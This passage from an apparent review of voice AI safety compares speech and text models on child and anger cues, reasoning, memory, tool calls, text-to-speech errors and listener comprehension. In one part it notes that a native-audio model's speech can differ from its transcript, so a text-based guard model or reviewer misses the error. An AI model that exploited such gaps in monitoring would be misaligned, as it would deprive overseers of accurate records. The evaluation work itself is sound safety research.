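GPT-4o-Audio answered all the children's questions as if an adult had asked. Gemini 3 Pro did best with people nearby, mostly by giving a warning and then answering.

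Under the strict scoring, a reply that told every user to get help with the drill, without mentioning a child, would get no credit even though it might protect one. A model can also rarely answer directly and still be unsafe. Kimi-Audio answered only 17.5% of the angry speakers directly, but just 1.3% of its responses showed awareness, and the rest were broken, off-topic or generic.

Most of the speech was synthetic. When three adults recorded the scripts for anger, a child listening, people nearby and one other background cue, average scores changed by no more than 3.2 points. Children's voices and slurred speech were not checked in this way, although human listeners identified both in at least 98% of clips. *Safety for Whom?*, which tested harmful requests, also found that Qwen2.5-Omni 7B was no more cautious with synthetic child voices than with adult ones.

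### Detecting a cue and acting on it

A model that gives a child full instructions for using a drill may have failed to recognise that the speaker was a child. It may also have recognised this but not used it in its answer, or it might give the same answer even if told the speaker's age. *VoxSafeBench* uses two checks to distinguish between these explanations.

In the first check, the researchers played the models the same recordings but asked a direct question, such as whether the voice was a child's or an adult's. Qwen3-Omni identified the child in 90.0% of recordings, yet only 0.5% of its answers to the original requests took the child into account. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 83.1% and 39.5%.

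The second check gives the same model the cue in writing. Let A be its awareness rate with audio, T its rate when the text states the cue, and R the rate of the best text model. The total shortfall then splits into two parts:

R − A = (T − A) + (R − T)

T − A measures how much the model's score improves when the cue is written, and R − T measures the shortfall that remains. For children's voices, Gemini 3 Pro falls short by 53.0 points, of which 45.5 disappear when the cue is written and 7.5 remain. Together with its score on the direct question, this suggests that the model usually detects that the speaker is a child and can produce a suitable response, but does not use what it detects when it responds.

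Anger is different because stating it in writing raised Gemini 3 Pro's awareness only from 16.3% to 32.0%, so most of the shortfall has nothing to do with sound. It is debatable whether this is a defect, since someone who is irritated while cooking may simply need to know how to use the knife.

The direct questions are weaker evidence than they appear. Mimo-Audio got the child-or-adult question right in only 1.0% of recordings, which is possible only if nearly all the recordings were of children. A model that always answered "child" would have scored close to 100% without detecting age. A separate test with child, middle-aged and older voices is more informative, because a fixed answer would score about a third. Qwen3-Omni scored 59.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 76.0% and human listeners 95.0%. The stronger models do detect age, but less reliably than Qwen3-Omni's 90% on the direct question implies.

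A direct question also steers the model towards the cue, while an ordinary request does not. *VoxSafeBench* describes an analysis in *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) that offers a possible mechanism. Early layers of the models encoded vocal cues, but middle layers concerned with the content of the words progressively suppressed them.

In a plain cascade, the text model cannot act on these cues, and the words alone are unlikely to provide the same information. *SPARC* (2026) found no reliable evidence that the systems it tested could tell from transcripts whether two speakers were in the same age group.

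### When the answers should differ

If a child's voice makes full drill instructions unsafe, an agent is wrong to give the same answer in speech as in text, even though doing so is consistent. The argument for using the voice is that it conveys facts users rarely state. A young child will not think to mention their age, and a drunk driver may not admit to drinking. Text agents face the same problem without any vocal evidence, and *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* argues that speech gives models a chance to reduce a risk that remains in text. Models would lose that chance if their spoken answers had to match their typed ones.

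The argument against letting the speaker's voice change the answer is that the agent can only guess the speaker's age or mood, and voices mislead people as well as models. Tam and Chen checked 200 volunteer profiles and found that the speaker's reported age or sex differed from how they sounded in 23% of cases, mostly in age. Emotion is even harder for models to recognise. The best model in *VoxSafeBench* recognised anger in 64.3% of recordings.

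Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when the trait it looks for is rare. Suppose that 5% of an agent's users are children, and that it recognises 90% of them but mistakes 10% of adults for children. Among 1,000 users it would correctly identify 45 of the 50 children and wrongly identify 95 of the 950 adults:

P(child | identified as a child) = 45 / (45 + 95) ≈ 32%

About two thirds of the people it treated as children would be adults. The same adults, those with high or light voices, would be misjudged repeatedly.

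An agent can detect a vocal cue correctly and still misinterpret it. *VoxSafeBench* asked models whether slurred speakers sounded drunk or sober, but slurred speech can also be a sign of a lasting disability or a stroke. An agent that assumed drunkenness could deny ordinary help to a disabled person or fail to send a stroke patient to hospital.

Making models more responsive to voices in general could also strengthen the bias seen with equally qualified candidates and encourage profiling. When asked to infer private facts such as income, education and health from a voice, Qwen3-Omni refused 0.26% of the time and GPT-4o-Audio 44.7%. Gemini 3 Flash placed speakers in the correct one of three income groups 51.7% of the time. That is better than chance, so the guess could influence how an agent treats people, but it would be wrong for about half of them.

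Much of the disagreement is about what the agent does with its guess. "If you're under 18, get an adult to help with this" protects a child and delays an adult mistaken for one by only a few seconds, whereas a refusal denies that adult an answer. A guess can therefore be too uncertain to justify a refusal but still justify a warning or a question. If the agent hears other voices, it can ask whether the user is free to talk, which is a reasonable question even if the voices came from a television.

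Guessing a speaker's traits from their voice is harder to defend when a better source exists. Age can matter to a decision about surgery, but the agent can get it from the patient or the medical record, and guessing it from the voice only adds a risk of error. In hiring, the voice provides no relevant information, so any influence it has on the choice is a fault.

Gentle responses do not entirely remove the unfairness. If an agent asks only some users their age, women with high voices will be asked more often than men with deep ones. Asking everyone would be fairer, but it would lengthen each conversation and teach users to ignore the question. How much of that burden is justified depends on the potential harm, so a home-repair assistant that children often use has more reason to ask than a tax helpline.

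When a child's voice conveys a fact that matters to the answer, the spoken question should be compared with a typed question that says a child is asking.

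## Reasoning and following instructions in live conversation

An agent may be less likely to reason correctly and follow its instructions in a live call than in a typed chat, even if it recognises every word and the caller's voice has no bearing on the answer. Suppose a pharmacy instructs its phone agent in writing to ask whether a caller takes any other medicines before ordering a warfarin refill, and to transfer the call to a pharmacist if they do. Early in a call, someone mentions taking ibuprofen for a bad back, and several turns later they ask for a warfarin refill. A safe agent has to connect the instruction with the earlier remark and transfer the call.

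### Less time to reason

Many language models now reason before they answer by generating intermediate text, where they can try out approaches and correct mistakes. People typing will usually tolerate the wait. On the phone, several seconds of silence can make a caller think the line has gone dead, so developers of voice agents aim to start replying within a second or so. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sets the limit for real-time conversation at 1.5 seconds. In its tests, GPT-5 took 4.5 seconds to start a written answer at a low reasoning setting and 36 seconds at a high one.

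A voice agent can start on time by speaking before it has finished reasoning, but it can't take back what the caller has already heard. It can correct a false statement such as "I've ordered your refill", but Lin and colleagues argue that early mistakes tend to carry through the rest of a spoken reply. Interruptions add time pressure because the agent has to stop, take in the new words and begin another reply within the same time limit.

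Some agents fill the silence instead. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) describes a voice model that speaks a preset acknowledgement while it waits for a tool (an outside program, such as the pharmacy's ordering system). The acknowledgement fills the delay while the tool runs, but the model has already decided to place the order before it speaks. A voice product may also run on a smaller, faster model than the text product, as Claude's did until July 2026.

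### The VERA benchmark

Lin and colleagues built VERA, a benchmark of 2,931 spoken questions, to measure how much reasoning declines in voice products. They started with about 22,000 items from five written tests. They used language models to remove questions that needed a diagram or gave the listener too much to remember, and to reword the rest for speech, for example by writing out numbers and symbols. A speech synthesiser then read the questions aloud.

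Lin and colleagues tested 12 voice systems and compared them with text models, from the same developer where possible. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its grades matched human grades for 97.8% of a sample of 1,000. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two text models and two voice systems. LiveAnswer is a cascade that the researchers built themselves.

| Track | Questions | GPT-5 (text) | GPT-4o (text) | GPT-realtime (voice) | LiveAnswer (voice) |
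|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 115 | 74.8 | 10.4 | 6.1 | 59.1 |
| Web research | 1,107 | 12.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 13.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 161 | 42.2 | 21.7 | 13.0 | 31.7 |
| Long documents | 548 | 80.8 | 12.2 | 9.3 | 0.2 |
| Facts | 1,000 | 48.3 | 37.5 | 27.4 | 31.0 |
| Average of the tracks | | 51.7 | 16.5 | 11.3 | 27.0 |

GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting scored 40.4 percentage points higher on average than GPT-realtime, OpenAI's voice model at the time. The gap was 21 points on factual questions and 69 on mathematics. The other commercial and open voice models did no better than GPT-realtime on average, and most answered none of the mathematics questions correctly.

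Speech itself probably explains only a small part of the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-realtime. GPT-4o, a text model that does not reason at length before answering, started its replies after about one second and scored only 5.2 points higher than GPT-realtime. The gap was largest on long documents, where the models received the document as text and only a question of about four seconds as audio. GPT-5 could also search the web, which Lin and colleagues do not list as enabled for GPT-realtime.

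Lin and colleagues compared voice models with strong text models, because typing questions into a voice model would still test a model designed for speed. They acknowledge that they therefore cannot isolate the effect of speech. VERA instead measures what a user could lose by switching from a strong text product to a voice product. Whatever its cause, that loss matters to someone who expects the same answer from both.

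### More time and a separate reasoning model

Lin and colleagues tested whether voice models reason better with more time, using Audio Flamingo 3, which has an optional thinking mode. With thinking on, the delay before it replied rose from 2.4 to 15.1 seconds, but its average accuracy went from 1.7% to 1.5%. This is a weak test of whether limited time causes poor reasoning, because the model scored below 5% on every track in both modes and may have had too little ability to benefit from the extra time.

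Extra reasoning may also do little to help models handle the way people phrase spoken requests. Hu and colleagues tested one small text model on 164 arithmetic questions, with and without its reasoning mode. Without reasoning, typos from hitting a neighbouring key lowered accuracy by 6.8 points, and conversational wording lowered it by 6.4. With reasoning, the typos lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points, but conversational wording still lowered it by 5.5.

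LiveAnswer transcribed the question, passed it to GPT-5 for reasoning, and used a faster model, Llama 3.3, to turn GPT-5's work into a spoken explanation as it progressed. Its average score was more than twice that of GPT-realtime, and it slightly outscored the low-effort version of GPT-5 on web research. But in mathematics it scored 15.7 points lower than GPT-5 did in text. Lin and colleagues attribute most of this gap to Llama 3.3, which sometimes introduced contradictions. LiveAnswer almost always failed on long documents, where the answer had to reproduce an exact passage.

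LiveAnswer took an average of 10.5 seconds to start speaking, far too long for a phone call. Speech recognition accounted for 9.7 of those seconds, so a faster recogniser could remove most of the delay without reducing the time for reasoning.

The systems also failed in different ways. GPT-realtime and Google's Gemini voice model were less likely than the average system to go off topic or fail to give a final answer, so their mistakes more often came in fluent, complete replies, where they are hard for a caller to notice. LiveAnswer was more likely than average to contradict itself or state unsupported facts.

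### What newer voice models have changed

VERA predates the current generation of voice products. GPT-Realtime-2 brings more reasoning into the voice model itself, while GPT-Live passes harder questions to a text model, much as LiveAnswer did. GPT-Live has a similar weakness because its voice model has to decide when to pass a question on and then report the text model's answer accurately.

*Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) provides the clearest evidence on newer models, in a paired test of 354 conversations in ten languages. Each conversation depends on something the user said earlier, such as a fact, a standing instruction or a correction. Six models received the user's turns either as a written transcript, including hesitations and false starts, or as audio. The English audio came from real speakers, and a speech synthesiser produced the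 rest. The agent's earlier replies were always the same written text, and each model generated only the final reply.

Another language model checked each reply against a list of about four requirements. A conversation counted as a success only if the reply met all of them. The last two columns of the table consider only the requirements that a model met when it read the transcript, and show the percentage that it also met when it received audio.

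| Model | Success with transcript | Success with audio | Instructions still followed | Earlier facts still used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Omni | 60.9% | 60.2% | 92.9% | 88.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.0% | 54.4% | 82.7% | 79.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.0% | 50.0% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Doubao Seed Lite | 48.4% | 42.4% | 84.3% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3.5 Omni | 40.1% | 38.1% | 85.3% | 81.9% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 64.0% | 32.4% | 56.9% | 61.3% |

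Muse-Spark, from Meta, was the best of the six with transcripts and the worst with audio. Qwen3.8 Omni did almost equally well with both, so a large gap is no longer inevitable. But with audio, it still failed to use about one in nine of the earlier facts it had used with transcripts. Its total barely fell because it also met some requirements with audio that it had missed with transcripts. Some of these changes might also have occurred between two runs on the same transcripts.

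The gap also depended on the language. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 2.8 points in English and 14.7 in Chinese, its best non-English language on transcripts. With Japanese audio, Muse-Spark followed only 40.4% of the instructions it had followed in writing. Using a synthetic voice for English changed both models' scores by less than one point, so synthetic speech is unlikely to explain the whole difference between English and the other languages. However, the researchers could not check this in each language.

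Other work also suggests that stronger models have less trouble with speech. In *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (2026), adding a written copy of the user's request to the audio and video improved the scores of 27 of the 30 model configurations tested, but the strongest models' scores changed little.

### Losing track over many turns

A model may forget something it heard earlier because it never recognised the words. The ten-language study tested this by having each model transcribe the user's speech, then giving it those transcripts in place of the audio. Muse-Spark's success rate rose from 32.4% with audio to 58.6% with its own transcripts of the whole conversation, which recovered most of the difference between audio and the correct transcript. The model could evidently recognise most of the words it needed, but used them much less reliably as audio than as text.

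Replacing only the earlier audio turns with transcripts raised Muse-Spark's success rate by 20.1 points, while replacing only the latest turn raised it by 6.2. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gains were 5.7 and 2.8 points. In both models, most of the recoverable loss therefore involved the earlier turns. The models may handle older audio worse, or there may have been more of it to replace. Qwen3.8 Omni gained nothing from the transcripts.

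Smaller open models can deteriorate as a conversation goes on. In *The Context Trap*, Tam, Chang and Chen (2026) compared native-audio models with cascades that used the same models in text mode, using 500 sales dialogues that averaged 20 turns. A language model rated each reply for consistency on a scale from 0 to 100. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni scored 29.7 when it handled the audio directly and 76.6 as part of a cascade. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the scores were 70.5 and 87.0.

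The smaller version's naturalness rating fell from 51.4 to 23.9 within seven turns. Sound quality stayed steady, so Tam and colleagues conclude that the problem lay in how the model handled the dialogue. Unlike the other models, MiMo-Audio scored slightly higher for consistency when it handled audio directly (74.0) than in a cascade (70.0). Even so, all three native-audio versions misunderstood users more than their cascaded counterparts did.

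The native-audio models both received and generated speech, so the experiment cannot show whether listening or speaking caused the deterioration. The cascade has better memory but responds more slowly. Tam and colleagues cite typical delays of 2 to 5 seconds for cascades and 200 to 320 milliseconds for native-audio models. A developer who chooses the faster design to keep a phone call natural may therefore get an agent that is worse at remembering the start of the call.

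### When speech triggers an action

An agent that can use tools can act as well as give advice. To order a refill, a pharmacy agent must choose the right program and fill in its fields, which engineers call arguments. If a caller asks for 2.5 mg tablets and the agent enters 5 mg, the ordering system receives a valid request for twice the dose, and the mistake may go unnoticed until the tablets arrive.

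In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how speech affects tool use. They had synthetic voices read aloud 313 written requests that required a tool, and checked whether models chose the right tool and arguments. Accuracy fell from 73.0% in text to 70.4% in speech for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, from 64.0% to 59.2% for GPT-Realtime-1.5, and from 62.2% to 60.4% for Qwen3-Omni. Transcribing the speech with a recogniser and giving the text to each model produced results within 1.5 points of direct audio, so neither design had a clear advantage.

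Many individual results changed despite these small net losses. Across six synthetic voices, a model failed on 12% to 18% of all recordings after making exactly the right call in text. Speech must have improved some other calls, though scoring differences and random variation probably explain part of the gap between these failures and the net losses.

The most common failure was a wrong argument, which accounted for 57% of these cases for Gemini and 54% for GPT-Realtime-1.5. The models had usually chosen the right action but filled in a wrong or incomplete detail. Better recognition of names and numbers would help with these errors. But in 26% to 37% of the cases, depending on the model, the model erred in deciding whether or how to use a tool. Laskar and colleagues take this as a sign that better speech recognition alone would not be enough.

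A second test measured how often models held off on using a tool when they should, for instance because they needed to ask a question first. With spoken requests, GPT-Realtime-1.5 held off in 73.1% of cases and Qwen3-Omni in 43.9%. An agent that doesn't hold off might place the pharmacy order without asking about other medicines. Laskar and colleagues did not report the same breakdown for typed requests, so it is unclear how much of the problem comes from speech.

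Qwen3-Omni's accuracy fell by 24.6 points when the researchers rewrote the typed requests to be more ambiguous, compared with 1.8 points when the requests were spoken clearly instead of typed. The effect of ambiguity matters for voice agents if people are vaguer when they speak than when they type.

### Different answers to the same content

A model can also answer the same simple question differently in text and in speech. *VākQA* (2026) tested factual questions in Telugu, a language of southern India. When the questions were spoken instead of written, Gemini's answers were worse for 21.2% of them, better for 13.1% and equally good for the rest. In one case, Gemini correctly answered "mango" in text but named a festival in speech, apparently because it confused similar sounds.

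Factors other than speech also make answers unstable. Translating the typed questions into English made 18.8% of the answers worse and 16.5% better, so changing the language affected about as many answers as changing to speech, although the net loss was smaller. Hu and colleagues found that running the same typed question twice changed whether the answer was correct 7.5% of the time. Researchers who run a paired test without repeating the typed questions will therefore attribute to speech some changes that would have happened anyway.

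Researchers only partly understand what inside the models makes them perform worse with speech. Hsu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of the Modality Gap*, describe a persistent loss of performance with speech in four open models. Pictures of text can have a similar effect. van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, found that all 15 models they tested sometimes answered the same question differently depending on whether it was presented as text, an image or a mixture of both, even when the model had read the image perfectly.

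Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, investigated how such disagreements arise. They gave three models multiple-choice questions, with the content given as either audio or an image. When a model chooses its answer, its internal state is a long vector. Cho and Park found a small set of directions in that vector from which they could predict the chosen option. Outside those directions, they found a second signal that helped predict whether the model's answers to the audio and the image would differ.

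To find out which signal affected the answers, they shifted the vector along each set of directions in turn:

h′ = h + αBδ

B contains the directions being tested, δ specifies a combination of them, and α sets the size of the shift. Shifting the answer directions for only the audio or only the image made the two answers diverge, while applying the same shift to both mostly kept them in agreement. Shifting the signal that predicted disagreement had almost no effect on the answers. Cho and Park did not test whether the same pattern holds for speech and text. If it does, a developer might be able to use that signal to detect when a spoken answer is likely to differ from the typed one, but would have to change something other than the signal to prevent it.

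### From forgotten facts to unsafe advice

In the pharmacy call, the operator's instruction is written, so the model receives it in the same form whether the customer types or speaks. But the remark about ibuprofen exists in a call only as sound from several turns earlier. The closest measurement comes from the ten-language study, which tested how well models used earlier facts. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 79.8% of its successes when the conversation changed from text to audio. If the same rate applied to the pharmacy, the agent would overlook the ibuprofen in about 20 of every 100 calls where it would have remembered it in a typed chat.

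That figure is inferred from general ability and could be too high or too low. A warning about a well-known drug interaction may be easier to remember than the details in a benchmark, and the required question about other medicines gives the agent a second chance to find out what else the caller takes. But a real caller may be harder to understand than the recordings, and an agent under time pressure may also skip the question.

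None of these studies of reasoning, memory and tool use counted unsafe outcomes. *RedVox* did, but its results do not simply follow general performance. Audio did not significantly increase Gemini 3.1 Pro's unsafe or controversial replies in *RedVox*, although the same model scored 8.6 points lower with audio in the ten-language study. An agent could therefore pass a test of spoken refusals and still order the warfarin. To measure how often that happens, researchers would need to give agents the operator's rules, run the same long conversations in text and speech, and count the times the agents break those rules.

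## What changes when the answer is spoken

The user may not hear the whole warning even when the agent recognises the question correctly, reasons well and writes a safe reply. Voice products usually shorten the reply and drop anything that needs a screen. Software then has to pronounce every number and abbreviation, and the user can cut the reply off at any point.

### A safe answer read aloud

In this invented example, an adult asks a cascaded agent how much paracetamol they can take for a headache. In the text app, the agent replies:

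> Adults can take 500 mg–1 g of paracetamol up to 4 times in 24 hours, with at least 4 hours between doses.
>
> - Don't take it with other medicines that contain paracetamol, including many cold and flu remedies.
> - Ask a pharmacist first if you have liver disease or weigh under 50 kg.
>
> Call 999 if your lips or throat swell or you have trouble breathing. The patient leaflet has more information (link).

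The operator has told the model to keep spoken replies short. The model writes, "You can take 500 mg–1 g of paracetamol up to 4 times in 24 hours. Avoid other medicines that contain it. Ask a pharmacist first if you have liver disease or weigh under 50 kg. Call 999 if your throat swells." After the second sentence the user says, "Great, thanks," and the agent stops without speaking the last two.

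| Written answer | What the user heard | Step that changed it |
|---|---|---|
| 500 mg–1 g | "five hundred milligrams one gram" | Text-to-speech |
| At least 4 hours between doses | Nothing | Shortening |
| Exception for other medicines with paracetamol | The rule, but no mention of cold and flu remedies | Shortening |
| Exception for liver disease or low weight | Nothing | Interruption |
| When to call 999 | Nothing | Interruption |
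| Link to the leaflet | Nothing | Shortening |

This user might take two doses an hour apart, or add a cold remedy without realising that it contains paracetamol. But the model's written reply still mentions the pharmacist and the emergency number, so a reviewer reading it would find only some of the losses.

### Shortening for listeners

Developers have good reasons to shorten spoken replies, since listeners have to take in each sentence as it comes and can't skim a long answer or go back to check a dose as readers can. For *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2024), researchers had a speech synthesiser read out GPT-4's answers to 80 prompts, and survey participants found the answers significantly harder to understand when spoken. The paper recommends concise replies with "minimally sufficient information", and its sample instructions for a voice assistant rule out lists and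 parentheses.

It is hard to say how much information is enough when a reply contains warnings. *SALMONN-duo* (2026) instructs a simulated voice assistant to use one or two short sentences and no lists, tables or citations. That suits the casual conversations the researchers wanted to simulate. But the paracetamol answer contains a dose, a minimum interval, two exceptions and an emergency instruction, and a model limited to two short sentences will leave something out.

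A test that rewards brevity could encourage such omissions. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by scoring brevity and accuracy separately in simulated customer service calls. An agent loses accuracy points if, for example, it looks something up and leaves out an important caveat from the result. But it could still leave out a caveat that comes only from the model's training, as in the paracetamol example, without affecting its score.

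### How software pronounces doses and drug names

Text-to-speech software first has to work out which words the characters stand for, a step called text normalisation. For example, "1 g" should become "one gram", and the dash in "500 mg–1 g" should become "to". The software then predicts how each word sounds and generates the audio. Some systems use a separate program for normalisation, while others learn the whole process from recordings.

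Rules that work for one kind of number can fail for another. *CoSE-E* (2026), a benchmark of mixed-language speech in business settings, uses a program that spells out any run of four or more digits and leaves shorter numbers unchanged. This works well for a serial number, but it would turn "1000 mg" into "one zero zero zero milligrams". It would also leave "999" unchanged, so a later step would have to identify it as an emergency number rather than a quantity.

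A language model can use context to normalise text, but it makes its own mistakes. *EmergentTTS-Eval* (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini for this, and the model often spelled out abbreviations that people pronounce as words. It also rewrote "$12.40½" as "$12.40 5/10".

The measured error rates depend heavily on the text. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) reports a test of numbers, money, abbreviations, codes and formulas in which the best system read only 65.7% of the English items acceptably. Many of the items, such as an equation from thermodynamics, are much harder to read aloud than a dose, so the figure is a poor guide to how often systems would misread ordinary medical advice.

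Text-to-speech software may mispronounce drug names that were rare or absent in its training data. Researchers usually look for mispronunciations by running speech recognition on the synthetic voice, but the recogniser's own mistakes can look like mispronunciations. *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (2026) reports that at least one of two other recognisers identified the correct word in 39 of 66 apparent errors. After allowing for such mistakes, the researchers found pronunciation errors in 0.08% to 0.30% of all words, depending on the test set, and in 1.7% to 5.7% of very rare words. The mispronounced words were mostly names, archaic or foreign words and abbreviations. The range for very rare words is probably the better guide to unfamiliar drug names, though the test did not focus on them.

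### When the voice and the transcript differ

In a cascade, the reply exists as text before anyone hears it, so a guard model can check the exact words, or a pharmacist can approve a fixed script in advance. Text-to-speech may still misread the text, but the operator knows what the user should have heard.

When a native-audio model generates speech directly, the words on the screen are less certain to match the words the user hears. The model may produce text alongside the sound, or the app may transcribe the sound afterwards, and either method can result in differences.

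*τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) measured how often voice agents' speech differed from its transcript in simulated calls where the agents collected names, dates and other details. An AI judge compared the two, looking for mispronounced, added, missing or clipped words. It found a clear mismatch in 2.1% to 2.5% of utterances from GPT-Realtime-2, depending on the reasoning setting, 3.6% of those from Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and 4.1% of those from Grok's voice model. These rates are approximate because, in a check against human judgements, a fifth of the judge's flags were wrong and it missed a quarter of the real defects.

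Such errors are hard to catch afterwards. If the voice says "forty" but the transcript has "four", a text-based guard model and a human reviewer reading the transcript will both find a correct instruction.

Bogavelli and colleagues found that three native-audio models, which generate speech directly, spoke 97.7% to 99.6% of their turns correctly, compared with 91.3% to 98.9% for seven cascades. However, the test was stricter for cascades, because the judge could compare every word with the intended text. For native-audio models, the judge checked only important details, such as codes and amounts, that had come from the caller or from a tool.

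Most of the errors in both kinds of system involved codes and other strings of letters and numbers, which a caller can't correct from context. Even a low error rate adds up over a call. If an agent speaks each turn correctly with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance that it makes no mistake in n turns is:

P(no mistakes) = pⁿ

If each spoken turn independently has a 98% chance of being error-free, about 18% of ten-turn calls would contain at least one spoken error.

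### Interrupted warnings

Written answers often put warnings last, where an interruption is most likely to cut them off if the answer is spoken. The voice agent described in *TASTE2* (2026) stops generating speech and discards all unplayed audio as soon as it detects the user's voice, before speech recognition has identified any words. This makes the agent responsive, but it cannot yet tell "stop" from an encouraging "mm-hm".

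Full-duplex models, which listen while they speak, can learn the difference. *DuplexAct* (2026), a benchmark for these models, requires them to keep talking after a brief acknowledgement, and to shorten the rest of the answer but keep the key information if an impatient user wants a shorter one. *What Did I Just Say?* (Zhou, Ao and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-Realtime-2.1 kept talking after 93% of brief acknowledgements and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live after 83%.

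After a genuine interruption, the agent has to track how much of its reply the user heard. This is difficult because models generate text faster than a voice can speak it. By the time the user in the example says "Great, thanks," the model has already written the instruction to call 999. If the user then asks whether there is anything else to know, the model may treat the warning as delivered and answer no.

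Zhou and colleagues had models recite sequences such as numbers, months or the letters of a word, then interrupted them partway through and asked about their progress, for instance which item they had just said. GPT-Realtime-2.1 answered correctly in 43.8% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live in 30.3%. Reciting a sequence is an artificial task, and a model may keep better track of a short piece of advice.

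The researchers also built a model that receives its own speech as an extra input once the user has heard it. It answered 73.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 7.8% for an otherwise identical model without this input. But the extra input made the model worse at handling interruptions in general. It responded to 60% of them, down from 83%, and carried on after 72% of brief acknowledgements, down from 93%.

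Operators can have the same difficulty when they review calls. The logs that Bogavelli and colleagues used record the text sent to the speech synthesiser, not the audio played, so they do not show exactly where an interruption cut off a reply.

### What listeners understand and remember

A user who hears every word may still take in less than a reader would. In *Parallel Corpus Analysis of Text and Audio Comprehension*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2025) gave health texts to 487 people in the United States, either in writing or in a synthetic voice. After each text, participants answered two multiple-choice and two true-or-false questions and wrote down what they remembered.

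For patient instructions from hospitals and clinics, readers answered 86% of the questions correctly and listeners 66%. For medical journal texts, readers answered 76% correctly and listeners 58%. Readers also remembered more. Guessing would get half of the true-or-false questions right, so gaps of about 20 percentage points are large.

The patient instructions averaged 961 words, or more than six minutes of speech at 150 words a minute, which is far longer than a typical spoken reply. Length does not fully explain the gap, though, because it was almost as large for the journal texts, which averaged only 237 words. A user can also ask an agent to repeat or explain something, which participants could not do with a recording.

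Two experiments from 2015 found the opposite. In *The Effectiveness of Health Animations in Audiences With Different Health Literacy Levels*, 231 people aged 55 or over recalled spoken health messages better than written ones. In *The Effect of Modality and Narration Style on Recall*, people recalled 34.5% of audiovisual health information and 29.8% of written information. In both experiments, the format accounted for only about 1% to 2% of the variation in recall.

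Pictures may explain the conflict, because someone watching an animation can look at it while listening, whereas a reader has to switch between the image and the words. Neither experiment tested a conversational agent, but the results from Ahmed and colleagues are a better guide to voice-only advice because a phone call has no pictures. In *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, Hussein (2026) proposes a framework, not yet tested, that would require developers of voice agents for health to show that patients understand what they hear and can act on it.

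### Trust in a human-like voice

A pleasant, natural voice might also make people more willing to follow bad advice. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) tested whether the kind of voice affects how people respond to a diagnosis. In the study, 81 people read descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and then listened to a recommendation. One synthetic voice was expressive, with audible breaths and hesitations, and the other was flat and mechanical. The researchers wrote the explanations in advance and used the same ones for both voices.

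After a spoken explanation of two or three sentences, participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the recommendation contradicted it and in 1.2% when it agreed. Whether the voice sounded human made no significant difference, even though participants clearly noticed the contrast between the two voices.

The experiment does not show whether a human-like voice increases trust in wrong advice, because the researchers did not score any diagnosis as correct. It also had no written condition, so it cannot show whether people follow spoken advice more readily than text. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often rated human-like voices as more trustworthy, but evidence that such voices are more persuasive was inconsistent.

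People sometimes detect bad advice. In *But it sounded confident*, participants rated their trust in inaccurate medical advice from a chatbot about two points lower than in accurate advice. The experiment did not compare voices.

Users can also trust an assistant less without a screen. *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, a 2018 study of Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant, found that participants trusted Siri most. They liked that it showed the words it had recognised and links to several websites, while one participant called the other assistants' answers "just vocal snippets". All three assistants have changed considerably since then, but a spoken answer without sources is still harder to check than a written one with links.

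### Speaking the question and reading the answer

Many people do not both speak to an agent and listen to its replies. In *Breaking barriers*, Govathson, Chetty-Makkan and colleagues (2026) tested Your Choice, an app that uses a language model to discuss HIV prevention, with 130 adults in South Africa. The first 100 could only type and read. The other 30 used a version with dictation and spoken replies, which the developers had added partly for people with limited literacy.

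Of those 30 people, 28 dictated at some point. Nine dictated throughout, and another nine did so for more than half of the conversation. Twenty-one people never used the spoken replies, and the other nine used them for only part of the conversation. At least 19 people must therefore have dictated questions and only read the answers.

The sessions took place in early 2024, lasted 15 minutes and used older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Instant. They were in English, which was the first language of fewer than a third of the 130 users. Some people may find a second language easier to read than to understand when spoken. Users' habits could be different at home, in another language or with a more natural voice.

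If someone dictates a question about paracetamol and reads the answer, the agent may still mishear a word, but the person can reread the dose, see both exceptions and open the leaflet.

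## Ways to bring the two interfaces into agreement

A caller has no screen for checking the transcript or rereading the advice, so a voice agent needs other safeguards. The agent can ask about words it may have misheard. Its operator can apply the same safety rules to calls and chats, and separately check what the caller says and what the agent says. The developer can train or adjust the model to treat spoken requests more like typed ones.

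### Deciding when to ask again

If the recogniser turns "two hours" into "two days", the agent can recover the right duration by asking the caller. Every question takes time, though, and callers lose patience. A simple rule weighs the two:

Confirm when p × H > c

Let p be the chance that the agent has a detail wrong, H the harm if it acts on the mistake, and c the annoyance of one unnecessary question. H and c have to be in the same units, so we set c to 1 and measure H as a multiple of it.

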